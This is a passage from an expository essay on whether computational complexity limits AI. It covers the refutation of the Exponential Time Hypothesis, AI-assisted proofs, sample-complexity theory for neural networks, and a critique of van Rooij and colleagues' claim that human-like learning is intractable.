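All these methods leave open whether 3-SAT needs exponential time in the worst case. Researchers had reduced the running time over the years, but it remained exponential. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer whose running time grows roughly as 1.618^n, against 2^n for trying every setting. Schöning's random method brought the base down to 1.333, and later improvements were small. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which such progress has a limit, with every algorithm for 3-SAT needing at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case for some fixed number c above zero.

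In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the hypothesis with computer-checked proofs. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) credits the core algorithm to an internal model that found it without human input while writing 14 million tokens (short pieces of text). The algorithm also counts the working settings, which is harder than finding out whether one exists.

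o(n) stands for a quantity that, as a fraction of n, shrinks toward zero as n grows. A running time of 2^o(n) therefore eventually falls below 2^(0.1n), 2^(0.001n) and 2 raised to any other fixed fraction of n. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gives the exponent in the new result as roughly n/√log n. If we ignore constant factors and take the logarithm to base 2, this exponent is a quarter of n at 65,536 switches and falls to a hundredth of n only at about 10^3010 switches.

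This is still far more than polynomial time. At 65,536 switches, n³ is 2^48, whereas the new formula gives 2^16,384. The algorithm has no practical benefit yet. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that its algorithm becomes faster than plain trial and error only above 10^10,000 variables.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) why the result doesn't extend to every problem in NP. A travelling salesman problem can be translated into 3-SAT, but the translated version has so many more variables that using the new algorithm is no faster. The best known worst-case methods for the travelling salesman problem still take about 2^n steps. Subexponential algorithms for all of NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more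 slowly than any fixed power of n. The new algorithm is far slower than that, and whether P equals NP remains open.

Some descriptions overstate what the hypothesis claimed. An interview with its proposers in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) introduces it as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. Schöning's method had shown in 1999 that this was false for 3-SAT. Ryan Williams, a complexity theorist at MIT who had long doubted the hypothesis, told the interviewer he felt vindicated, while Impagliazzo expected almost no one outside the field to see immediate consequences.

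For the argument from exponential search, this mainly affects how much confidence a hardness conjecture deserves. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) lists reasons for believing that P and NP differ. One is that many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for SAT. Similar failures had supported the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so this now looks like weaker evidence. A better reason, according to the post, is that a fast algorithm for SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Williams had earlier cautioned against arguing from the methods people know. In *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, Allender and Williams (2025) rejected a published proof that SAT needs exhaustive search because the proof made an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

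AI has also helped to prove that some shortcuts do not exist. A determinant is a number calculated from a square table of numbers by adding and subtracting products. A 13 × 13 table has more than six billion of these products, but a standard method gets the answer in under a thousand multiplications. The permanent is the sum of the same products, with none subtracted. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* (2026) describes the proof by Anthropic's model Claude that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. So the critics are right that some problems need a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial. But the determinant has just as many products and is easy to calculate, so counting possibilities is not enough to tell which problems are hard.

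### Mathematical proof as a search

Finding a proof means searching a vast space. If a proof has 1,000 steps and ten plausible choices at each, there are 10^1000 candidates. Dreyfus used theorem proving as evidence against the optimists of his time. In 1960 the programmer Herbert Gelernter had predicted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. His own program had become famous for a proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Dreyfus pointed out that Pappus had found the same proof around 300 AD.

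On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he and Claude had found of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean, certified the proof as correct the next day. People had searched for a proof for more than 160 years without finding one, so Claude could not have copied it from its training data. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the approach until Claude moved well ahead of him near the end.

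Anthropic describes an earlier partial result from such a search. In August 2026, a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased version of Claude to attempt the hypothesis. The model tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of short programs and checked their guesses numerically against known values. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of text and a new bound connected with the hypothesis. That is a tiny amount of text compared with the number of possible texts. With 100,000 possible tokens, there would be 10^100 passages of just twenty tokens, so the model must have been excluding almost all of them without trying them.

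One success could be luck, so the overall rate matters more. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when no year had more than four.

Computers can generate and test candidate counterexamples quickly, and AI has found some famous ones. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an earlier Claude model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about polynomials. But djbinder found that counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

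Mathematics is now the clearest case of digital AI succeeding at new problems in an enormous search space, although 68 of those 100 problems remained unsolved. It has an advantage over many other activities because a computer can check a proposed proof exactly. A model can therefore make hundreds of bad guesses with little harm, and the check will identify a good one.

### Does complexity limit AI at all?

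Gwern's essay addresses a related claim, that AI cannot become much more capable than people because both face the same computational limits. Gwern reconstructs the argument from writers such as Ramez Naam, a novelist and technologist. Its premise is that most tasks requiring intelligence are NP-hard or worse, so any agent can solve only small cases. On this argument, the best agent can handle only slightly larger cases than its rivals, so it gains only slightly greater rewards and, over time, little extra influence.

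Gwern disputes nearly every step of the argument, most thoroughly the first. Hardness proofs usually concern exact answers to every possible case, but an agent can often accept an approximate answer, use randomness or rely on the special features of its own cases. It can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes that its owners have stuck to the floor. Naam had named protein folding as a problem with exponentially difficult cases. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments measure them, without simulating the physics exactly.

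Gwern's other objections vary in strength. One is that a powerful agent can use faster hardware and better code, but as with the panel of switches, this helps little if the search really takes 2^n steps. Another is that a slight advantage can bring a large reward, as in a winner-take-all contest. That may well be true, but it concerns how much influence an AI system would have, not whether it fails in unfamiliar situations. Gwern also quotes Aaronson's remark that if P and NP differ, the resulting limit would plausibly apply to human brains too. A machine would then need only heuristics that are better than people's, even if they are imperfect.

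The best reply to Gwern is that each of these methods depends on knowing something about the problem. Alpha-beta pruning works well if the program can guess which moves are good. Clause learning exploits regularities in the rules, and AlphaZero's network has learned from millions of games of the same kind. In an unfamiliar situation this knowledge may be wrong, and a program that has discarded 28 moves out of 35 cannot recover if the good one was among them. On this view, exponential growth causes brittleness indirectly. A full search would take too long, so every system has to rely on guidance, which may fail in situations unlike those it was based on.

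This argument is more plausible than the original, but it supports a weaker conclusion. It applies to people as much as to computers, because a chess master also ignores most of the legal moves. On this argument, how severe the failures are depends on how well guidance carries over to new cases, which neither NP-hardness nor the size of the search space determines. The mathematical results suggest that it can carry over a long way, unless, as some cognitive scientists argue, learning good guidance for human-like behaviour is itself intractable. A system can also partly compensate for poor guidance by searching more, as AlphaZero does when its search leads it to a different move from the network's first choice. But that requires time and a reliable way to test the alternatives. Claude could discard 650 failed ideas and start again, but a driverless car has to act within about a second and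 cannot undo a mistake.

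## Does learning need exponentially many examples?

Chess and Go programs can learn by playing millions of practice games. A system that interprets photographs or traffic has to learn from examples that people collect, and these can include only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. This is the data version of the argument from exponential search.

### The case from computer vision

Yuille and Liu supported this version with a thought experiment in *Deep Nets*. A graphics program can draw a single object using 13 settings, such as the camera's position, the lighting and the object's texture. If each setting has 1,000 possible values, the program can draw 10^39 different images, about 10^30 times as many as in any dataset at the time. Real scenes hold many objects, and these can hide parts of one another in exponentially many ways.

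They saw some known failures as early signs of the problem. One object detector's score for finding a sofa ranged from 0.1 to a perfect 1.0, depending on the viewpoint. When researchers pasted a guitar into a picture of a monkey in the jungle, a network took the monkey for a person and the guitar for a bird. Presumably its training images showed people with guitars and birds in jungles, but few monkeys with guitars.

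Yuille and Liu doubted that deep networks "in their current forms" could cope, but expected such networks to be part of the solution. They made an exception for tasks with little variety, such as reading medical scans, where the pancreas is always close to the duodenum. They also noted that a person sees only about a billion images a year, so there must be some way to learn without seeing every combination.

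They proposed compositional models, which learn parts and the rules for combining them. One read the distorted, overlapping letters of CAPTCHAs (the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots) much better than standard deep networks did. They also wanted models of how a three-dimensional scene produces an image, so that a system could guess a scene, draw it and compare the drawing with the actual image. For testing, they recommended searching for the worst cases instead of averaging over random ones. They admitted that learning the parts and rules is hard, but all of these methods run on digital computers.

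All 10^39 images, however, come from one short program with 13 settings, each with 1,000 possible values. A learner that could work out each setting separately would have only 13 × 1,000, or 13,000, values to tell apart.

### The curse of dimensionality

If d variables can each take ten values, a table of all their combinations has 10^d cells. A learner that treats every cell as unrelated to the others needs an example from each. With 20 variables, it needs 10^20 examples, which would take about 3,200 years to collect at a billion a second.

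Most learning methods assume that similar inputs have similar outputs, so one example also tells them something about its neighbours. Mathematicians describe how smooth a function is by a number α, which is roughly how many times one can differentiate it before the result becomes erratic. For n examples and a given α, the best squared error that any method can guarantee shrinks in proportion to

n^(−2α/(2α+d)).

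The number of variables, d, is in the denominator of the exponent, so when d is large the error falls very slowly as examples are added. To cut the error to a tenth, a developer needs 10^((2α+d)/(2α)) times as many examples. If α is 2, that is about 18 times as many for one variable, a million times as many for 20 and 10^26 times as many for 100.

This is the usual mathematical form of the curse of dimensionality. It is a worst-case result, because the guarantee must hold even for the hardest function to learn at the given smoothness. Greater smoothness can offset the curse. If α is half of d, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples, however many variables there are. The formula also applies to any learner that has only these examples and the smoothness assumption, whether it is a computer, an analog device or a brain.

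### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

If smoothness is not enough, a learner needs some other assumption, and critics sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no assumption works in general. David Wolpert published a well-known version in 1996. A lamp with three switches illustrates the idea. Together the switches have eight settings, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules for when the lamp lights. Suppose a learner sees what happens at seven settings and has to predict the eighth. Exactly two of the 256 rules fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the eighth setting, so any prediction is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

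The same holds for any number of switches. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) write in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that every learner has an average accuracy of 50% on unseen examples over all possible yes/no problems. Even a method that always bets against the pattern it has seen does as well as any other. Another version, from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, concerns individual tasks instead of an average. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly but another learner would do perfectly.

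Wolpert's average gives every possible rule equal weight, and nearly all possible rules have no pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so fewer than two in every 10^30 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 100 bits shorter than the string. The theorem therefore averages over problems that are almost all noise, which people couldn't learn either.

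Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems are much simpler than this and that neural networks have an inductive bias towards simple answers. They used trained networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets far below the size that random labels would need. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks still predicted well, although neighbouring "pixels" were unrelated. In another test, the language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained networks with random weights tended to produce simple sequences.

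This is a good reply to the claim that learning cannot work in general. It is weaker evidence that learning will work on unfamiliar inputs, because the simplest rule that fits the training examples may be the wrong one. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, "green background" may be a simpler rule than any based on the shape of cows. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the theorem from failures on out-of-distribution inputs.

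They also calculate that if a developer tests 100 million models on the same 20,000 examples and picks the best, that model's true error rate is within 3.4 percentage points of its measured one, with more than 99% probability. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. By the same formula, squaring the number of models to 10^16 would less than double the examples needed for an equally good guarantee. A learner can therefore choose among exponentially many candidates without exponentially many examples, if new inputs come from the same distribution as the examples.

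### Data with few underlying dimensions

A greyscale photograph with a million pixels is a list of a million numbers. But if the object, camera and lighting can vary in only 13 ways, the possible photographs lie on a 13-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the million-dimensional space. A learner that exploits this structure can replace d = 1,000,000 with d = 13 in the formula above. With α = 2, cutting the error to a tenth then takes about 18,000 times as many examples, instead of 10^250,001 times as many.

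That is an enormous saving, but the number of examples needed still grows exponentially with the number of underlying dimensions, and a street scene has many more than 13. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the theory of deep learning, raises two further problems. Real data often depart from the tidy surfaces that theorists assume, and the learner has to discover the surface from the data. Nobody knows whether it can do this efficiently for complex data.

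The answer may also depend on only a few combinations of the inputs, as when one switch out of twenty controls the lamp. Danhofer and colleagues describe how a network may learn such a function in two phases, first finding the relevant combinations and then fitting the answer to them. They caution that most proofs of this apply to very shallow networks and to training methods that developers seldom use.

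### Barron's theorem

Another escape applies to functions that do not oscillate too much. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, studied networks with a single layer of n adjustable units between the input and the output. He measured a function's oscillation by treating it as a sum of waves and adding up their strengths, each multiplied by its frequency:

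C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

where ω is a wave's frequency and f̂(ω) its strength. If C is finite, some network with n units has an average squared error of at most (2rC)²/n for inputs within a distance r of the origin. The number of variables does not affect how fast this bound falls.

Older methods add up n building blocks fixed in advance. Barron proved that the error they can guarantee falls no faster than (1/n)^(2/d). With 20 variables (d = 20), cutting the error to a tenth takes ten times as many units in a network, but 10^10 times as many fixed blocks. The network does better because training can adjust its units to suit the function.

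The proof treats the function as an average over infinitely many possible units and draws n of them at random. The error of a random sample shrinks as 1/n in any number of dimensions, much as the accuracy of an opinion poll depends on the number of people polled and hardly at all on the country's population.

Barron extended the result to learning from examples in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*. With N examples and a suitable number of units, the error is at most of the order of C√((d/N) log N), where d is the number of variables. If C stays the same, doubling the number of variables requires roughly twice as many examples to keep the same error bound.

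However, as Barron pointed out, C may grow exponentially with the number of variables, d. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) explains that requiring C to be finite is a stricter condition in higher dimensions, so the theorem covers a smaller share of functions there. Barron did list many functions for which C grows only in proportion to d or √d. But he knew of no method that provably finds a good network in polynomial time.

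### Functions built from small parts

Compositional structure is the way to avoid needing exponentially many examples that is closest to Yuille and Liu's proposal. A full table of answers for 20 variables with ten values each has 10^20 cells. Suppose instead that a binary tree of small functions produces the answer, with each function combining two variables or intermediate results into one. Each function reduces the count of numbers by one, so getting from 20 to one takes 19 functions. If the intermediate results also have ten possible values, each function needs a table of 100 cells, and the whole tree needs 1,900.

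Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues proved the corresponding result for neural networks in *Why and When Can Deep* (2016). To approximate every function of n variables with smoothness m to within an error ε, a network with one hidden layer needs about ε^(−n/m) units. For functions with a binary-tree structure, a deep network with a matching structure needs only about (n − 1)ε^(−2/m). With 20 variables, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, these formulas give 10^20 and 1,900 units, ignoring constant factors. The deep network can have extra connections, as long as it contains the tree.

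These figures count units, but a similar calculation works for examples. There are 10^1900 ways to fill in the 19 tables. If a candidate set of tables is wrong on more than 1% of inputs, the chance that it fits 440,000 random examples perfectly is below 0.99^440,000, or about 10^−1920. Even among 10^1900 candidates, it is extremely unlikely that any with this much error would fit every example. If the learner doesn't know which variables feed which table, there are also about 8 × 10^21 possible trees, but allowing for them takes only about 5,000 more examples. Fewer than half a million examples are therefore enough to find a nearly correct answer in a space of 10^20 inputs.

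Guarantees are weaker for smooth functions and real networks. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks with more weights than training examples by limiting the overall size of the weights instead of their number. The table uses the paper's formulas to show how many times more examples a learner needs to cut its guaranteed squared error to a tenth, assuming a smoothness of 2 and ignoring logarithmic factors.

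| What the guarantee assumes | 16 variables | 1,024 variables |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth function with no known structure | 10^5 | 10^257 |
| A binary tree, and fewer weights than examples | about 32 | about 32 |
| A binary tree, and any number of weights | 10^18 | 10^42 |

The new guarantee is far better than the general one at 1,024 variables, but it is still astronomically large, and it is worse at 16. Huang and colleagues do not know how close it is to the best possible, so the last row may reflect the limits of current proofs more than the limits of networks. Finding out how fast a real model improves requires measuring it.

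### Is every useful function compositional?

Poggio and his colleagues make the bolder claim that every function a computer can calculate efficiently has compositional structure. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists GPT-5 as a co-author, starts from a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each step depends on only a few symbols, so one can lay out the whole calculation as a circuit of small gates, each with at most three inputs. If the calculation takes polynomial time, the circuit has polynomially many gates. Replacing each gate with a tiny neural network gives a deep network of polynomial size that calculates the same function.

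So if a task has any efficient solution, a deep network of manageable size can carry it out. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks neural networks must store exponentially many cases. But the result is too general to explain why some functions are easier to learn than others. It covers ciphers, for example, which are quick to compute with the key but designed so that nobody can work them out from examples.

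Danhofer and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe, then no polynomial-time method can learn every circuit of polynomial size from examples of its inputs and outputs. Learning may therefore still require exponential search. A modest number of examples may single out the right tables, but finding them among 10^1900 candidates may still take too long. The theorem doesn't show that vision or language are among the hard cases, though some cognitive scientists have offered a proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable.

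Some compositional functions are provably easy to learn. In a staircase function, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term adds one variable to the term before it. Training can find x₁ first, because x₁ affects the answer by itself, then use x₁ to find x₂, and so on. The product x₁x₂x₃ alone gives no such clue if each variable is randomly +1 or −1, because knowing one or two of the variables doesn't help predict the product. Danhofer and colleagues report that suitable deep networks can learn staircase functions in polynomial time.

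Showing the learner intermediate results also helps. In the tree example, a learner that sees the output of every small function can fill in each table separately, without searching for combinations that fit the final answer. Danhofer and colleagues suggest that ordinary text gives language models many of these intermediate steps, and that models can produce their own when they reason in writing. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) tested a version of this idea. If each task has T steps, with D possible operations at each step, there are D^T possible tasks, or 100,000 for five steps and ten operations. The theory predicts that training on about D of them, ignoring logarithmic factors, can be enough to learn the rest. In experiments on parity, which asks whether an odd number of selected switches are on, the models did poorly when they had to answer directly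 but generalised well when they wrote out the steps.

### A test with new combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested Yuille and Liu's worry more directly. They trained image classifiers to recognise two properties at once, such as colour and shape. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations. The researchers might train the network on 20 of these, with each colour appearing in two shapes and each shape in two colours, and then test it on the other 80.

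Training on more varied combinations helped the networks recognise new ones, but adding more images of the same combinations did not. With little variety, the networks relied on misleading features, but with a lot of variety they began to represent an image as a sum, with one part for its colour and another for its shape. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representation has exactly this form, two combinations for each colour and each shape are enough to recognise all the rest. For ten colours and ten shapes, the network then has to learn 20 parts instead of 100 combinations.

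The result partly supports both sides. A larger dataset may not fix the problem if it repeats the same combinations, and even LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple". But a learner doesn't have to see every combination if its training data are varied enough. In the same study, existing vision models, including versions of CLIP and DINO released between 2021 and 2023, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. The experiments used only two labelled properties at a time and mostly artificial images, so they don't establish how well newer and larger models handle unfamiliar photographs.

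### Average accuracy and accuracy everywhere

Most of the favourable results concern average error, and a low average can hide large errors on rare inputs. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) asked how many examples a learner needs to be accurate on every possible input, assuming that the correct answers come from an unknown neural network of a known size. The number grows exponentially with the number of variables and with the network's depth. For 15 variables, seven layers and an error of at most 1/1,024, their formula gives about 10^160 examples. For a low average error, the number of examples need only grow polynomially with the number of variables.

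The difference arises because even a small network can have a narrow spike in its output, which affects so few inputs that the examples will probably all miss it. Neither choosing the examples cleverly nor using a better training algorithm removes the exponential growth. A good network exists in this case, since a network produced the answers, but the examples aren't enough to identify it. *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds* (2021) names this problem the theory-to-practice gap.

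This theorem is the best mathematical support for the data version of the argument. Berner and colleagues point out that uniform accuracy matters when the inputs in use differ from those in training, because a new distribution may concentrate on the inputs where the error is large. But the theorem assumes that the learner knows nothing about the answers except the size and limits of the network that produced them. It doesn't apply if, for example, the learner also knows that the function is a polynomial with few terms. It also doesn't depend on digital hardware, so a person with only the same examples and knowledge would miss the same spikes.

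A system can also fail on unfamiliar inputs without any exponential growth. *Deep Nets* cites early captioning datasets in which giraffes always appeared with trees, and models trained on them that failed to mention a giraffe standing in the open. The same can happen in the tree of 20 variables. Suppose the first table combines variables 1 and 2, which always have equal values in the training examples. The training examples then fill only ten of the table's 100 cells. A trillion more examples like these would leave the other 90 empty, and the learner would have to guess whenever the two variables differ. As few as 90 well-chosen examples might fill those cells, if somebody knew to collect them.

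## Has human-like learning been proved intractable?

Efficient methods can learn staircase functions from examples, but most cryptographers believe that none can learn a good cipher. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved that no efficient method can learn human behaviour either. They conclude that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, so anything engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". They accept that thinking is a form of computation and that a program with human-like behaviour could exist, but claim that nobody can find it in a feasible amount of time.

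### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia learns from pairs (s, b), in which s describes a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and a situation takes up to n bits to describe. Ingenia can draw pairs at will from a distribution D, but has room only for programs up to a length K. The task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A within that length such that

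Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains those a person might show in situation s. The left-hand side is the probability that the program picks a behaviour in B_s when s is drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability that a random guess would do so, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The learning method may fail on most attempts, as long as it succeeds with probability at least δ(n).

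Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than one over some fixed power of n. For example, both could be 1/n², which is one in a million for situations of 1,000 bits. If 5 out of 1,000 possible behaviours would be human-like in each situation, random guessing scores 0.5%. A program that scored 0.5001% would pass, and the method would need to find such a program only once in a million attempts.

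Ingenia has other advantages over real engineers. Ingenia's data contain no errors or sampling bias, whereas real developers use text and images from the internet and rarely know exactly what situation prompted a behaviour. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

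### From learning to a known hard problem

The proof is a reduction. It shows that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would also quickly solve a problem that computer scientists already have reason to think is hard. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem Perfect-vs-Chance and base their claim that it is hard on a result in Hirahara's 2022 paper *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

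In Perfect-vs-Chance, a solver receives a length limit k and can draw pairs consisting of an n-bit string and a one-bit label. Either some efficient program within that limit always predicts the label, or no program within it beats a coin toss by more than 2^(−n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. If c is one half and the strings have 10,000 bits, that margin is about 10^−30. The solver has to find out which case holds.

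Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could then proceed as follows.

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours and one is right, so random guessing scores 50%.
2. Run the learning method to get a program.
3. Test the program on new pairs.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats 50%, and "chance" if it doesn't.

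If the method succeeds in 1% of runs and its successful programs score 51%, the probability of at least one success in a thousand runs is more than 99.99%. Testing each program on a million new pairs is enough to tell 51% from 50%. In the "chance" case, no program of the permitted length can reach 51%, so the solver will almost never be wrong. The procedure takes polynomial time if the learning method does. Therefore, if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so is AI-by-Learning. Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem.

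### Where the hardness comes from

Hirahara's proof starts from an NP-hard puzzle in which a safe has rules about which groups of people may open it, and adding a person never disqualifies a group. The goal is to find the smallest group that can open the safe. Hirahara gives each person a long random key. To make an example, he picks a random bit as the label and splits it into shares so that only a permitted group can recover the bit. He then scrambles each share so that only a program containing the right person's key can read it. The scrambled shares form the input.

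A program that contains the keys of a permitted group always predicts the label, but one too short to hold enough keys can do little better than guess. Finding the length of the shortest accurate program therefore amounts to finding the size of the smallest permitted group.

Hirahara notes that an accurate program for these examples is easy to find if its length doesn't matter. The label depends only on whether a certain selection of the input bits contains an odd number of 1s. A learner can find a suitable selection by solving simultaneous equations, one for each example. With 1,000-bit inputs there are 2^1000 possible selections, but 75,000 examples make it almost certain that any selection that fits them is right on at least 99% of new inputs. The calculation takes about a minute at a billion steps a second. The hard part is deciding whether a much shorter program would also work.

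Developers don't need the shortest possible program. Van Rooij and colleagues allow Ingenia to buy more memory, and with enough memory, Hirahara's hard cases become easy. Ciphers would probably still be unlearnable. But nobody has proved that learning without a limit on program length is NP-hard, and Hirahara describes serious obstacles to proving it.

### The assumption behind the theorem

Hirahara's translation of NP problems into learning problems uses random choices. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that randomised methods cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time with a small chance of error (written NP ⊄ BPP). This assumption implies that P and NP differ, and both claims are widely believed but unproved.

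The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not refute Hirahara's theorem, because the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time. Hirahara mentions the hypothesis only when discussing other researchers' results, so his theorem does not depend on it.

However, NP ⊄ BPP implies only that the time needed for learning outgrows every polynomial. This is not enough to support van Rooij and colleagues' claim that learning would take an astronomical amount of time. A stronger assumption would help, for example that 3-SAT takes at least 2^(n^c) steps for some fixed c above zero. The new algorithms are consistent with this assumption too, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^0.99. But even exponential growth doesn't determine the size at which a problem becomes impractical. A method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps needs only 1,024 steps when n is 10,000.

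Hardness in theory can also coexist with much practical success. In *Respect the P v NP Problem* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow argues that AI and other advances already provide most of the benefits people would expect if P equalled NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken.

### Guerzhoy's objection

The most serious problem with the proof is its treatment of D. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour in different situations. But in the reduction, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample from in polynomial time. D has to include Hirahara's scrambled shares, because the solver feeds them to Ingenia's method. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on those shares, and then the solver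 could not use its output to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to illustrate the gap. If we replace "situations" with photographs and "behaviours" with labels, every step of the proof still holds, and it appears to show that nobody can feasibly train a program to classify ImageNet, even though researchers did so in 2012.

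Guerzhoy gives a simpler example, which avoids the possible objection that ImageNet is a fixed collection while the theorem concerns how difficulty grows. The task is to learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. This rule is easy to learn for images of any size, yet the same substitution would "prove" the task intractable.

He compares the error to calling one particular SAT problem hard because SAT in general is NP-hard, when that problem might be an easy one whose rules each involve only two switches. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would have to use some fact about human behaviour, and this proof uses none beyond the assumption that a computer could generate that behaviour efficiently.

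This also undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is a lower bound on the real one. Perfect data and a low bar for success make the task easier, but requiring a method to handle every efficiently generated distribution makes it harder, possibly by far more. Van Rooij and colleagues have proved that, assuming NP ⊄ BPP, no efficient method can learn from every such distribution within the length limit. They have not proved that human behaviour is one of the distributions on which every efficient method fails. Their result is less surprising than that would be, since ciphers are probably unlearnable too.

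### Could someone repair the proof?

A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like". Guerzhoy notes that human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, people's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the photographs they react to have regularities that random pixels lack. One might argue that human behaviour is still so varied that almost any pattern turns up in it somewhere. The paper doesn't prove this, though Guerzhoy says a proof would be very interesting. He reports that van Rooij has stressed the restriction of D to efficiently sampleable distributions. That restriction is too weak to help, because it still admits strings that no person would ever produce.

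Inductive bias is another obstacle to proving that human-like learning is intractable. Despite the no-free-lunch theorem, a learner can do very well on one kind of data. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet had a built-in bias towards patterns that can appear anywhere in a picture. A proof would have to rule out every learner whose biases suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy concedes that we may never find the right biases for human-level AI, but nobody has proved that they don't exist.

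Someone might instead try to repair the proof by finding an unlearnable part of human behaviour, but it would have to matter in its own right. People can follow algorithms, and some algorithms produce output that looks random to anyone who sees only the inputs and results. But working memory is small, so people usually carry out long calculations on paper. Learning may become much easier if the training data include these written steps. The data might also contain computer code for any algorithm complicated enough to make learning hard. If the data leave out the steps, the task may be unlearnable for an uninteresting reason. Guerzhoy's extreme case is a person who encrypts messages with a secret random key as long as the message. Neither a learner nor another person could predict the results without the key.

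Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from evolution. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced organisms with human-level language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This is less convincing than his main objection. Any language users that evolution produced would have counted as a success, whereas Ingenia has to match a distribution of behaviour given in advance, which might be much harder. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like behaviour is learnable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable.

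### The case for van Rooij and colleagues

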